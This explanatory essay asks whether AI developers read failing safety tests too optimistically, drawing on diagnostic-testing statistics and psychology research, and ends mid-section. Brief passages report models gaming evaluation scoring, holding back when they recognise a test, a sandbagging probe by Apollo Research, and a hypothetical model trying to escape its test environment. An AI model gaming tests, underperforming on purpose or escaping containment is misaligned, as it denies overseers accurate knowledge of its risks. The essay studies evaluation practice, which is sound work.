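# Do AI developers read failing safety tests too optimistically?

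## What it means to reinterpret a failing safety test

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one before releasing it. Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Others check the model's conduct, such as whether it deceives its users or gets around limits they have set. Company staff then interpret the results and decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

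Interpreting the results takes judgment because scores can be wrong for many reasons. A task may be impossible to solve, or the answers may have leaked into the model's training data. When a score looks alarming, someone has to decide whether the model is dangerous or the test is flawed. That person has often already seen the score, and often works for a company that wants to release the model. Whether people in that position err more often towards reassurance than towards alarm is an empirical question, but it has to be framed carefully.

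### From test to release

An evaluation tests an ability or a kind of behaviour. It has a set of tasks, a way of scoring them, and a setup (prompts, tools, memory and a budget of attempts) that lets the model attempt them. Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do, and it can change a score a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A score therefore belongs to a model and a setup together. An elicitation failure occurs when the setup doesn't bring out an ability that the model has, so the score understates it.

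A threshold is the level of ability or behaviour at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies and nine of them had set thresholds. Only seven said they intended to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

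Most thresholds describe a real-world effect that no test measures directly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI uses stand-ins for this, such as questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. For its automated tests, it sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached the level. Developers then have to judge what a score shows about the model's ability and whether that ability meets the threshold as worded.

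At OpenAI, under the April 2025 version of the framework, staff compile the scores into a report, with notes on anything that should affect how to read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for deeper work such as expert probing or laboratory studies. Its recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The scores don't bind anyone: the group also exercises "holistic judgment", which takes in how sound the tests were. If the automated scores all stay under their marks, the group may recommend no further action, whereas a score over a mark opens the question without answering it. On the other hand, OpenAI also commits itself to treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. (The company was revising these rules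 by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

Anthropic's process relies even more on argument. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a risk assessment, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Early versions of the policy prescribed particular evaluations. In 2024 the company replaced these with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, reasoning that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious.

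Ruling out a threshold means concluding that a model is below it, which has become harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In a post the same month about a rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a similar problem in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them didn't show that the risk was high either, but the company applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

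That last step matters because a developer can be unsure how to read a result and still make a cautious decision. A model that crosses a threshold may also still be released. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra protections after rating its hacking ability Critical, the level above High (*Safety overview*, 2026). When a model fails a test, the developer usually risks added cost and delay, and only sometimes the release itself.

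The public learns how a developer interpreted its safety tests mainly from the system card, a report on a model's tests and risks that the developer usually publishes at release. System cards vary in how much they disclose. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard because many of these reports leave out how the developer ran its tests and how the results shaped its conclusions. Under their checklist, developers would report what result would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would overturn their conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether staff disagreed. Without that information, an outsider can see the score and the developer's conclusion but has little idea how the developer got from one to the other.

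### Four ways to change what a result shows

A failing result, on its face, puts a model over a danger threshold or below a required standard of behaviour. People reinterpret the result when they see it and then change their judgment of what it shows. Four kinds of reinterpretation come up repeatedly. The examples here are invented.

- The developer calls a bad result an artefact. A model solves nine hacking tasks out of ten, and reviewers throw out five of the solutions because the model had found the answers in a stray file.
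- The developer accepts a low score from weak elicitation as low ability. A model does badly at planning experiments when it has no search tool and one attempt per question, and the company concludes that it can't plan experiments.
- The developer rereads or moves the threshold. A model doubles the speed of a research team for a month, and the company decides that its policy was always about speed sustained over a year.
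- The developer asks graders or respondents again. Two experts out of six call a model's plan for making a toxin workable, the company sends those two a clearer marking guide, and one of them changes her mind.

Accepting the result of a poorly run test belongs here even when the score seems fine, because someone still has to decide what the flaw in the test means. In a 2024 review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low. That judgment may well have been right, but it was a belief about what a better test would have shown, and only running one could check it.

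Moving a threshold can also be innocent. One way for AI to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is to double the pace of AI progress. The wording left open whether the threshold would be met if AI tools sped research up enormously but other factors slowed it down, keeping overall progress level. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold was meant to catch a runaway acceleration. This reading is reasonable, and it also makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic still declared the threshold met that November. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based that decision on the models it expected to build, a day after stating in the system card for its newest model that that model fell short.

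### Good reasons to look again

Reinterpreting a failing safety test is sometimes justified, because AI evaluations are new and a developer that took every score at face value would often be wrong. OpenAI lists the main ways a score can mislead, some of which make it too high and others too low.

| What went wrong | Effect on a score for a dangerous ability | Correcting it moves the estimate of danger |
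|---|---|---|
| Test answers leaked into the training data | Too high | Down |
| The model exploited a shortcut in the scoring | Too high | Down |
| A file was missing, a tool failed or the answer key was wrong | Usually too low | Usually up |
| The model refused to attempt the tasks | Too low | Up |
| The model recognised the test and held back | Too low | Up |
| The setup gave it too few tools or attempts | Too low | Up |

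Downward corrections can be large. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from gaming the scoring, and excluding those lowered the figure to about 6 hours, a correction few people would object to.

Corrections that make a model look more dangerous are just as legitimate. If a tool crashes halfway through a hacking test and the evaluators repeat the run with a working one, the score will tend to rise. Further testing can also turn a doubt into a firm finding. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

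A safety test is harder to interpret when the model recognises it as a test. The model may behave better because it knows it is being tested, in which case a clean result deserves less trust. It may also treat an obviously staged scenario as a game, and a developer can then argue that its bad behaviour deserves less weight. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by letting it understand that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, versus none of the comparison samples. OpenAI took this as a reason for caution about a reassuring result, but a developer could just as easily use the same kind of evidence to explain away an alarming one.

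Which flaws developers find depends on when they look for them. Four of the six rows in the table lead to a higher estimate of danger, though the number of rows doesn't show how often each problem occurs. A developer who rechecks only the bad results, a habit known as one-sided review, will mostly find the flaws that made models look too dangerous, because the other flaws are in results that nobody rechecked.

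### Keeping the sign of the error

Signed error records the direction of each mistake as well as its size, which we need to tell whether judgments lean one way. Here it is the danger found later minus the danger judged at the time, so it is positive when the risk was greater than people thought. Absolute error is the same number without its sign.

Take five invented judgments, on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5.

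| Model | Danger as judged | Danger as later found | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 | +3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 6 | +2 | 2 |
| Average | | | +0.8 | 2.0 |

These judges were not very accurate, with an average absolute error of 2.0. Their average signed error was +0.8, so they leaned towards reassurance. An "optimistic lean" means an average signed error above zero across many judgments. Models A, C and E are missed hazards, which are dangerous models that the judges took to be safe. Model D is a false alarm. The judges overrated model B slightly but still classified it correctly.

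If they had judged model E at 8 instead of 4, its signed error would be −2, and the average signed error would drop to zero, while the average absolute error would still be 2.0. One changed judgment would remove the whole lean, so five cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. There would also still be two missed hazards and one false alarm. An average signed error of zero doesn't mean that the two kinds of mistake are equally common, let alone equally harmful.

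The column that is hard to fill in for real models is "danger as later found". A missed hazard sometimes comes to light, through better elicitation or through an incident. A false alarm tends to vanish: the developer adds safeguards, nothing bad happens, and nobody can easily tell whether the safeguards worked or were never needed. A tally of known mistakes could therefore show more missed hazards than false alarms even if the judges had no lean at all. (Plenty of missed hazards presumably never surface either, so the distortion could run the other way.)

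The sign of an error also causes confusion, because fields use "optimism" differently. Suppose a forecaster expects models to solve 30% of a set of hard hacking problems by the end of the year, and they solve 80%. People who follow the technology would call that forecaster a pessimist about AI, but the forecast was optimistic about risk, since the models turned out to be more dangerous than expected. So underestimating a dangerous ability counts as a positive error here.

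### Three claims that are easy to run together

Critics of AI developers sometimes move quickly between three different charges. The first is that the process is lopsided, for instance because staff recheck alarming results but accept reassuring ones without a second look. The second is that the conclusions understate the risk on average. The third is bad faith, meaning that someone knowingly slanted the result.

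Developers who check some scores more closely than others can still reach the right answers. If nearly all alarming scores in some area come from broken scoring, checking only those scores may do little harm. An even-handed process can also be wrong on average. For example, even careful evaluators will underestimate a new model if nobody yet knows how to bring out what it can do.

We can't infer much about motive from either of these. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which deliberately manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. But they also point out that AI teams test models and review the results under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes and misjudgments more likely. Tired people in a hurry could produce the same pattern of errors as dishonest ones.

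Each charge also needs different evidence. Records of which results a company rechecked, and why, would show whether the process is lopsided. Showing that the conclusions are biased would take later, better measurements of the same models, for both the reassuring and the alarming verdicts. Showing bad faith requires evidence of what particular people knew and intended, which a system card will rarely contain.

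## What happens when only the bad results are rechecked

Rechecking only the bad results can turn a cautious test into a reassuring one, even when every reviewer is honest and most of the corrections are right. This can happen without the tendency to doubt bad news that psychologists have studied in experiments, because one-sided review can remove failures from the count but can't add any that the test missed.

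### A hundred models

Suppose a developer tests 100 models, 20 of them dangerous and 80 safe. The test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 15% of the safe ones, which makes 16 true alarms and 12 false alarms. The other 72 models pass, including 4 dangerous ones.

Reviewers then recheck the 28 flagged models and leave the 72 passes alone. They're fairly good at it, and clear 70% of the false alarms. They also talk themselves out of 25% of the true ones. (The fractions below are averages over many batches of 100.)

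| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards | 4 | 8 |
| False alarms | 12 | 3.6 |
| Total errors | 16 | 11.6 |
| Missed hazards minus false alarms | −8 | +4.4 |

The review reduces total errors by more than a quarter, but most of the remaining errors are missed hazards, whereas most were false alarms before. If we score each missed hazard as +1 and each false alarm as −1, the average signed error across the 100 models goes from −0.08 to +0.044, which means the developer's conclusions are now too optimistic on average.

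Each time reviewers clear a flagged model, the balance in the bottom row rises by one, because they either remove a false alarm or create a missed hazard. Here they cleared 12.4 models, so it rose by 12.4. Even perfect reviewers would have cleared all 12 false alarms and none of the true ones, leaving 4 missed hazards and a balance of +4. That lean toward missed hazards would be harmless, because the review wouldn't have let any extra dangerous models through. To know whether rechecking did any damage, we need to know how many true alarms the reviewers cleared.

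Models that failed and were then cleared also deserve less trust than models that passed the first time. Of the 12.4 cleared models, 4 (about 32%) are dangerous, compared with under 6% of those that passed the first time. A cleared model is even riskier than an untested one, which has a 20% chance of being dangerous.

### How much worse is a missed hazard?

The review removed 8.4 false alarms and added 4 missed hazards. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Call the cost of a missed hazard M and the cost of a false alarm F. Ignoring the reviewers' time, the review is worth doing only if

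4 × M < 8.4 × F, which means M ÷ F < 2.1.

For rechecking only the bad results to reduce total harm, a missed hazard must be less than 2.1 times as harmful as a false alarm. If it is ten times as harmful, and each false alarm counts as 1, total harm rises from 52 (4 × 10 + 12) to 83.6 (8 × 10 + 3.6), even though the number of errors falls from 16 to 11.6.

The break-even ratio is the number of false alarms cleared divided by the number of true alarms cleared, so it depends heavily on how well reviewers can tell the two apart. If reviewers wrongly cleared 5% of the true alarms instead of 25%, the ratio would be 10.5.

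When a threshold concerns biological weapons, it's hard to believe that a missed hazard is only about twice as bad as a false alarm, which mostly causes delay and some unnecessary safeguards. For a milder fault, such as flattering users, a miss might well be less than 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm, in which case rechecking only the failures would make sense.

### The case for doubting bad results more

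Developers have a good argument for looking harder at failures. If most models are safe, a bad result is more likely to be an error than a good result is. In the example, 12 of the 28 flags are wrong (43%), against 4 of the 72 passes (6%). Reviewers who can check only ten results would expect to find about four errors if they checked flags, and perhaps one or none if they checked passes.

In HIV testing, one type of error can be much more common than the other. *Variation in Specificity of HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests over Place and Time* examined discordant results, in which one rapid test contradicted another. An estimated 90% were false positives and 10% were false negatives. The split varied by country, and in India 38% were false negatives, based on a fairly small number of cases.

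Rechecking everything can also do more harm than good. If the same reviewers rechecked the 72 passes with the same error rates, they would catch 70% of the 4 missed hazards, or 2.8. They would also wrongly overturn 25% of the 68 correct passes, creating 17 false alarms. Rechecking the passes is therefore worthwhile only if a missed hazard is more than about 6.1 times as bad as a false alarm (17 ÷ 2.8).

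The two break-even points determine which results the developer should recheck. If the cost ratio is below 2.1, it should recheck only the failures. Between 2.1 and 6.1, it should accept the test's verdicts, because these reviewers would do more harm than good whether they rechecked failures or passes. Above 6.1, it should recheck only the passes. One-sided review can therefore be the right policy, but for severe hazards that means rechecking the passes, which a company eager to release would be least likely to choose.

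The argument for doubting failures depends on reviewers being as error-prone with passes as with failures, which seems too pessimistic for tests of ability. If a model solves a hacking task once someone has fixed a broken tool, an alarm is unlikely to be mistaken. If reviewers wrongly overturned only 2% of the correct passes, they would create 1.4 false alarms while catching 2.8 hazards. Rechecking the passes would then be worthwhile even if a false alarm were as bad as a missed hazard.

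It also assumes that most models are safe. If 50 of the 100 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 40 dangerous models and 7.5 safe ones, and it would miss 10 dangerous ones. About 16% of the flags and 19% of the passes would be wrong, so a pass would deserve slightly more suspicion than a flag. Rechecking only the flags would also increase the total number of errors, because reviewers would wrongly clear 10 dangerous models and correctly clear only 5.25 safe ones. The review starts to add errors overall once about a third of the models are dangerous. It was easier to assume that most models were safe when they were far from the thresholds.

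### Retesting until a pass

A cruder way to overturn a failing result is to rerun the test until the model passes, a practice that regulators restrict in drug factories. Suppose again that the test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, and that the runs are independent. The chance of catching it three times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The model therefore has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three runs, compared with 20% in a single run.

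This rule nearly eliminates false alarms among the 100 models but more than doubles the missed hazards. Other ways of using three runs give very different results.

| Rule (independent runs) | Missed hazards | False alarms | Misses minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| Up to three runs, stopping at the first pass | 9.8 | 0.3 | +9.5 |
| Three runs, majority verdict | 2.1 | 4.9 | −2.8 |
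| Three runs, one failing result is enough to flag | 0.2 | 30.9 | −30.7 |

Repeating a test and taking the majority verdict reduces both kinds of error. But the developer has to decide on this rule beforehand and apply it to every model, including the ones that passed the first time.

Real runs are rarely independent, because a repeat uses the same model, the same tasks and often the same flawed setup. If the results were perfectly correlated, every repeat would match the first run, and a dangerous model would still get through only 20% of the time. In an intermediate case, suppose the test always catches 12 of the 20 dangerous models and catches each of the other 8 half the time. A single run still catches 80% on average. With three tries, the 12 never pass and about 7 of the other 8 pass at least once, so 35% of the dangerous models get through. Correlation lets fewer dangerous models through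 than independent runs would, but it also makes the repeats less useful, since a wrong answer key will produce the same false alarm every time.

Software engineers use a rule of this kind every day. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examines 10,000 consecutive builds of Chromium, the open-source browser that Google helps maintain. When a test fails, Chromium's system reruns it up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test "flaky" and lets the build through. If the first run and the five reruns were independent, a fault that each run had an 80% chance of catching would get through 74% of the time.

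The engineers' reason for the rule is that about 1.83 million of the failures came from tests that passed on a rerun, and only about 17,000 came from tests that failed every time. But the rule itself sorted the failures into these two groups, so it would count a real fault that appears only occasionally as noise.

Flakiness also persists, and 88% of the flaky tests had been flaky in at least one of the previous 35 builds. But 45% of the tests that failed every time had recently been flaky too, so ignoring tests with a history of flakiness would mean ignoring many consistent failures. Haben and colleagues then trained a program to recognise flaky tests and checked it on later failures. When it labelled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but labelling every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time. When nearly all alarms are false, a reviewer can be right about almost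 every alarm they dismiss and still dismiss most of the real ones. The program dismissed 1,768 (76%) of the 2,320 failures that the rerun rule had treated as real faults.

Evidence from Firefox also suggests that a test failure still matters even if the test later passes. *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests* compared test results with crash reports from users. Builds with flaky tests had a median of 514 crash reports in beta releases and 234 in production releases, roughly as many as builds with failing tests (508 and 291). Builds that passed every test had a median of 2. Differences in how many people used each build may explain some of that gap, so it doesn't prove that the ignored faults caused the crashes.

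### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers made a similar mistake for years when they evaluated new diagnostic tests. They compared a new test with an older, imperfect one and accepted the result wherever the two agreed. Where the two disagreed, they used a third test to decide the result. Hadgu (1996) showed in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* that this method, called discrepant analysis, makes the new test look more accurate than it is, even if the third test is perfect.

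The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, gives an example in its guidance on diagnostic studies. A new test agrees with another test on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. The best available test is then used on the 9 patients on whom they disagree, and it matches the new test for 8 of them. Correcting the record for those 8 raises the apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about 7 of the 211 patients on whom they agreed, and 6 of those 7 were ill. The new test's true sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, is 86%, but the sensitivity calculated from the corrected record would be 98%.

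Retesting only the disagreements would improve agreement even if a coin toss decided each retest, as the FDA points out. A retest can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but existing agreements can't become disagreements because nobody retests them. Similarly, rechecking only flagged models can never reduce the number of missed hazards, because those are in the models that weren't flagged.

Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, showed the effect in real data on chlamydia from 324 patients in China and Taiwan. The test under study found 20 of the 23 infections identified by cell culture, a sensitivity of 87.0%. After a DNA test was used to settle the ten disagreements between the two, the sensitivity rose to 92.3%. Alonzo and Pepe then added DNA results for every patient with a negative culture, and counted patients as infected if either culture or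 the DNA test was positive. They found two infections that both original tests had missed, and the sensitivity fell to 82.8%. With nine such infections, about 3% of the patients whom both tests had cleared, the sensitivity would have been 66.7%.

Alonzo and Pepe were particularly concerned about third tests that make the same kinds of errors as the new test. AI developers face this problem when the people rechecking a result use the same prompts and tools that produced it.

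Discrepant analysis can be better than doing nothing. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, agreed that it always raises the estimates of accuracy. But errors in the older test usually make a new test look worse than it is, so raising the estimates sometimes brings them closer to the truth. Researchers can't tell whether this has happened without also checking some of the cases where the two tests agreed. In a later paper, *Discrepant analysis*, Hadgu objected to the method on principle, arguing that researchers shouldn't use a new test's results to help determine the truth against which they judge it.

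Some researchers still recheck only the bad results. *Multicenter evaluation of the Idylla IDH1-2 Mutation Assay Kit*, a study of a test for brain tumours, sought a third result only for samples where the first two disagreed, and included it in the final analysis. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handled the problem better by investigating the disagreements and reporting the findings without changing the accuracy figures.

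### Verification bias

Rechecking only bad results also distorts what a developer learns about its own test. If it rechecked the 28 flagged models perfectly, it would find 12 false alarms and no missed hazards, because all the missed hazards are among the passes. After a few years, staff would have a record of many false alarms and no examples of a dangerous model passing. They could conclude in good faith that the test was too strict, and loosen it.

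Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get the definitive test. Begg and Greenes published a way to correct for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with an invented cancer scan of 500 people. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

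The correction scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, we should expect about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. If 5 of 40 biopsies after normal scans found cancer, we should expect 50 among all 400 people with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

Real studies can be just as misleading. The entry *Verification bias* in Catalog of Bias, an online reference work, cites a meta-analysis of stool tests for bowel cancer. The pooled sensitivity was 0.70 in studies with the bias and 0.36 in studies without it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

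A developer that checks only failures can still learn how often those failures are false alarms. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if the test result alone decides who gets checked, the measured share of positive results that prove correct is unbiased. In the example of the 100 models, the developer could accurately learn that 43% of its flags are false, but it would not learn how many dangerous models the test had passed.

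The remedy is to check some of the good results too, preferably a random sample. In an invented example of 3,000 specimens, Hawkins and colleagues showed that 800 definitive tests, spread across the agreements and disagreements, estimated sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 tests on randomly chosen specimens. An AI developer could likewise use better elicitation and more attempts to recheck a few passes much more thoroughly than it could recheck all of them.

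Small samples give only rough estimates, however. In the cancer example, finding 2 cancers instead of 5 among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. A developer that rechecked a random 20 of the 72 passes without error would have about a one in four chance of finding none of the 4 missed hazards.

Some AI researchers already recheck both good and bad results. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used AI judges to decide whether AI agents had done more than their users asked. People then rechecked a sample of positive, negative and borderline cases without seeing the judge's verdict. For one judge, they sampled 10 of 300 cases and disagreed with it on 3, all of which the judge had flagged. The researchers reviewed those three and concluded that the human had misread the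 marking guide. They may have been right, but once again only the disagreements were reviewed, and this time the review upheld the bad results. The researchers also acknowledged that ten cases per judge could reveal only large errors.

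## Experiments on how people treat unwelcome results

One-sided review does little harm if reviewers rarely explain away a true alarm. Psychologists test whether people tend to do this by giving everyone the same result and varying only whether it is good or bad news.

### The saliva test

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told volunteers they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a strip and watched to see if it turned green. They told some volunteers that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the same result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The people hoping to see green stared at the strip for much longer before they accepted the result, according to psychologist Dan Gilbert's account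 in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

People who got bad news were also more likely to repeat the test, listed more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate. Staff testing an AI model can similarly extend a run, repeat it or look for a reason to call the score an artefact. Waiting made no difference in the experiment because the paper strip was never going to change, but extending or repeating a noisy test gives the model another chance to pass.

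Ditto and Lopez also had people judge a student's intelligence from cards containing damning information. People turned the cards over one at a time and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few. It isn't obvious which group behaved worse, since the people who liked the student looked at more of the evidence.

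Extra doubt can improve people's reasoning. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan used a questionnaire to label 44 students as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. The students then had to test a claim that everyone with one of those labels had died early. They saw four cards, each representing a person, with the label on one side and early or late death on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", and the students could turn over two cards.

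If the claim is about people high in lability, the right cards to choose are "high" and "late death", because only a highly labile person who died late could refute it. Most people overlook the "late death" card. Among students whose own label was the one linked to early death, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others. The threatened students were trying to prove the claim wrong, which is the right way to test it.

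According to Dawson and colleagues, people ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of a claim they don't. Staff who ask the second question about a failing safety test may well find real flaws in it, but they would probably find flaws in a passing test too if they asked the same question about it.

### Wanting and expecting

One objection to the saliva experiment is that most of the volunteers presumably felt healthy, so a bad result was surprising as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to check surprising results more carefully. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) recounts how this objection nearly discredited research on motivated reasoning in the 1970s. Critics pointed out that every experiment said to show wishful thinking could be explained by what people already believed.

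Results from real medical screening give the objection some support. In *Biased Reasoning*, Renner studied people who had their cholesterol measured twice. They played down a bad first result only if they hadn't expected it, and a bad second result only if it contradicted the first. They didn't automatically accept good results either. If people doubted bad results only because they disliked them, those who expected bad news should have doubted it too.

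An AI developer that has tested many safe models likewise has some reason to expect the next one to be safe. But expectations can come from wishful thinking. If its staff had rechecked only alarming results, the false alarms they found would lead them to expect the next model to be safe. They would then doubt a failing result because of their expectations, as in the cholesterol study, but those expectations would rest partly on one-sided review.

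*Motivated Skepticism*, by Hagenbach and Saucet, separates the two more cleanly by comparing how people read the same kind of message when they care about the answer and when they don't. In its games, one player sends information to another, who should read it sceptically. For example, someone reading a report that gives only eight of ten scores should suspect that the missing two are bad. The information was about the reader in some games and neutral in others.

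People were less sceptical than in the neutral games when scepticism implied something unpleasant about themselves, but no more sceptical when it implied something pleasant. The bias therefore appeared only as a failure to question gaps in the evidence when filling them in would hurt. An AI developer could show the same bias by accepting a low score from a weak setup without asking what a stronger one would find. A record of which results its staff had rechecked wouldn't reveal this, because the mistake is failing to check.

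So expectation explains part of the extra doubt about unwelcome results, and perhaps most of it in some settings, but what people want to believe also seems to matter. It is sensible for a developer to doubt a failed safety test when they have good reason to expect a pass, but their wish to release the model is not evidence about whether it is safe.

### Do people learn more from good news?

Researchers have also measured how far people change their minds after good and bad news about their own future. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011), Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 unpleasant events, such as illness or burglary. After each estimate, participants saw how common the event was for someone like them, and later they estimated their chances again. When the figure was lower than their first estimate,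 they moved further towards it than when it was higher.

Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that this pattern was a statistical artefact, partly because the experiments can misclassify good and bad news. Suppose a woman thinks that 30% of people will be burgled, but puts her own risk at 20% because she has good locks. She then learns that the true figure is 25%. The experimenters would classify this as bad news because it is higher than her estimate for herself. But burglary is rarer than she thought, and if her locks still cut the risk by a third, she should lower her own estimate to about 17%. The experimenters would record this as a change in the wrong direction after bad news.

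The opposite mistake can happen with people who think their risk is above average. The two mistakes would tend to cancel out if both groups were equally common, but for many unpleasant events more people rate their risk as below average. Perfectly rational people could therefore appear optimistic. Shah and colleagues ran five experiments, analysed them in several ways and found no evidence of optimistic updating, though they acknowledged that every available method of analysis had serious weaknesses.

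Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017) that the effect survived in their own data when they used their critics' preferred methods. They also found it for pleasant events after correcting what they saw as flaws in the critics' experiments. Burton, Harris and colleagues, in *Optimism where there is none* (2022), found the same lopsided pattern for neutral events. Optimism can't explain that, so at least some of the pattern must come from the method.

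The dispute remains open, and the case against AI developers shouldn't rest on this effect. Even if the effect is real, it concerns people's beliefs about their own lives, which is different from interpreting a test score. The artefact is still a useful warning for anyone measuring optimistic bias. A score can be worse than a developer hoped but better than the developer had reason to expect from that test, and a study that confused hopes with expectations could find a bias where there was none.

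### Lucky escapes

People can also be too reassured by a result when they have no stake in it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to success, failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants tended to judge the near miss as a success. They gained nothing by rating the manager kindly, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation. They seem to have judged the decisions by their outcomes.

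In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had people run the daily operations of a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged, and told only some of them about earlier near misses. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen described a game of this kind in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for managers. Players decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a severe sandstorm was almost certain and had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three quarters of the players who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who hadn't heard this.

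People can reasonably feel a bit safer after a lucky escape, but the danger is that they feel much safer. If the 40% figure was right, the rover's past luck had no bearing on the next storm. If the drivers doubted the figure, one survival was some evidence that storms were less dangerous, but only weak evidence. For example, if the risk per storm is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the average risk is 30%. After the rover survives one storm, the chance that the risk is 50% falls from one half to about 36%, and the average risk falls to about 24%. Several survivals would justify a larger drop.

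A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they think of it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) discusses later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in which people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur went on to underestimate the danger and take more risks. When people saw it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect was reversed. If a model tries to get out of its test environment and fails because of a network fault, an AI developer's staff could likewise record either that the containment held or that the model tried to escape and a fault stopped it.

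What managers emphasise may affect how people describe a result. A study of NASA's safety climate, reported in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, found that people recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of the project. AI companies could try this fairly easily, although recognising a near miss is only the first step in responding to it.

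### Working for one side

Safety evaluators at an AI company work for the organisation whose product they judge, much as auditors are paid by the companies whose accounts they check. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that this arrangement biases auditors without their noticing. In their theory, an honest auditor could slide into misconduct by letting a borderline practice pass one year, tolerating something slightly worse the next to justify the earlier decision, and eventually helping to hide it.

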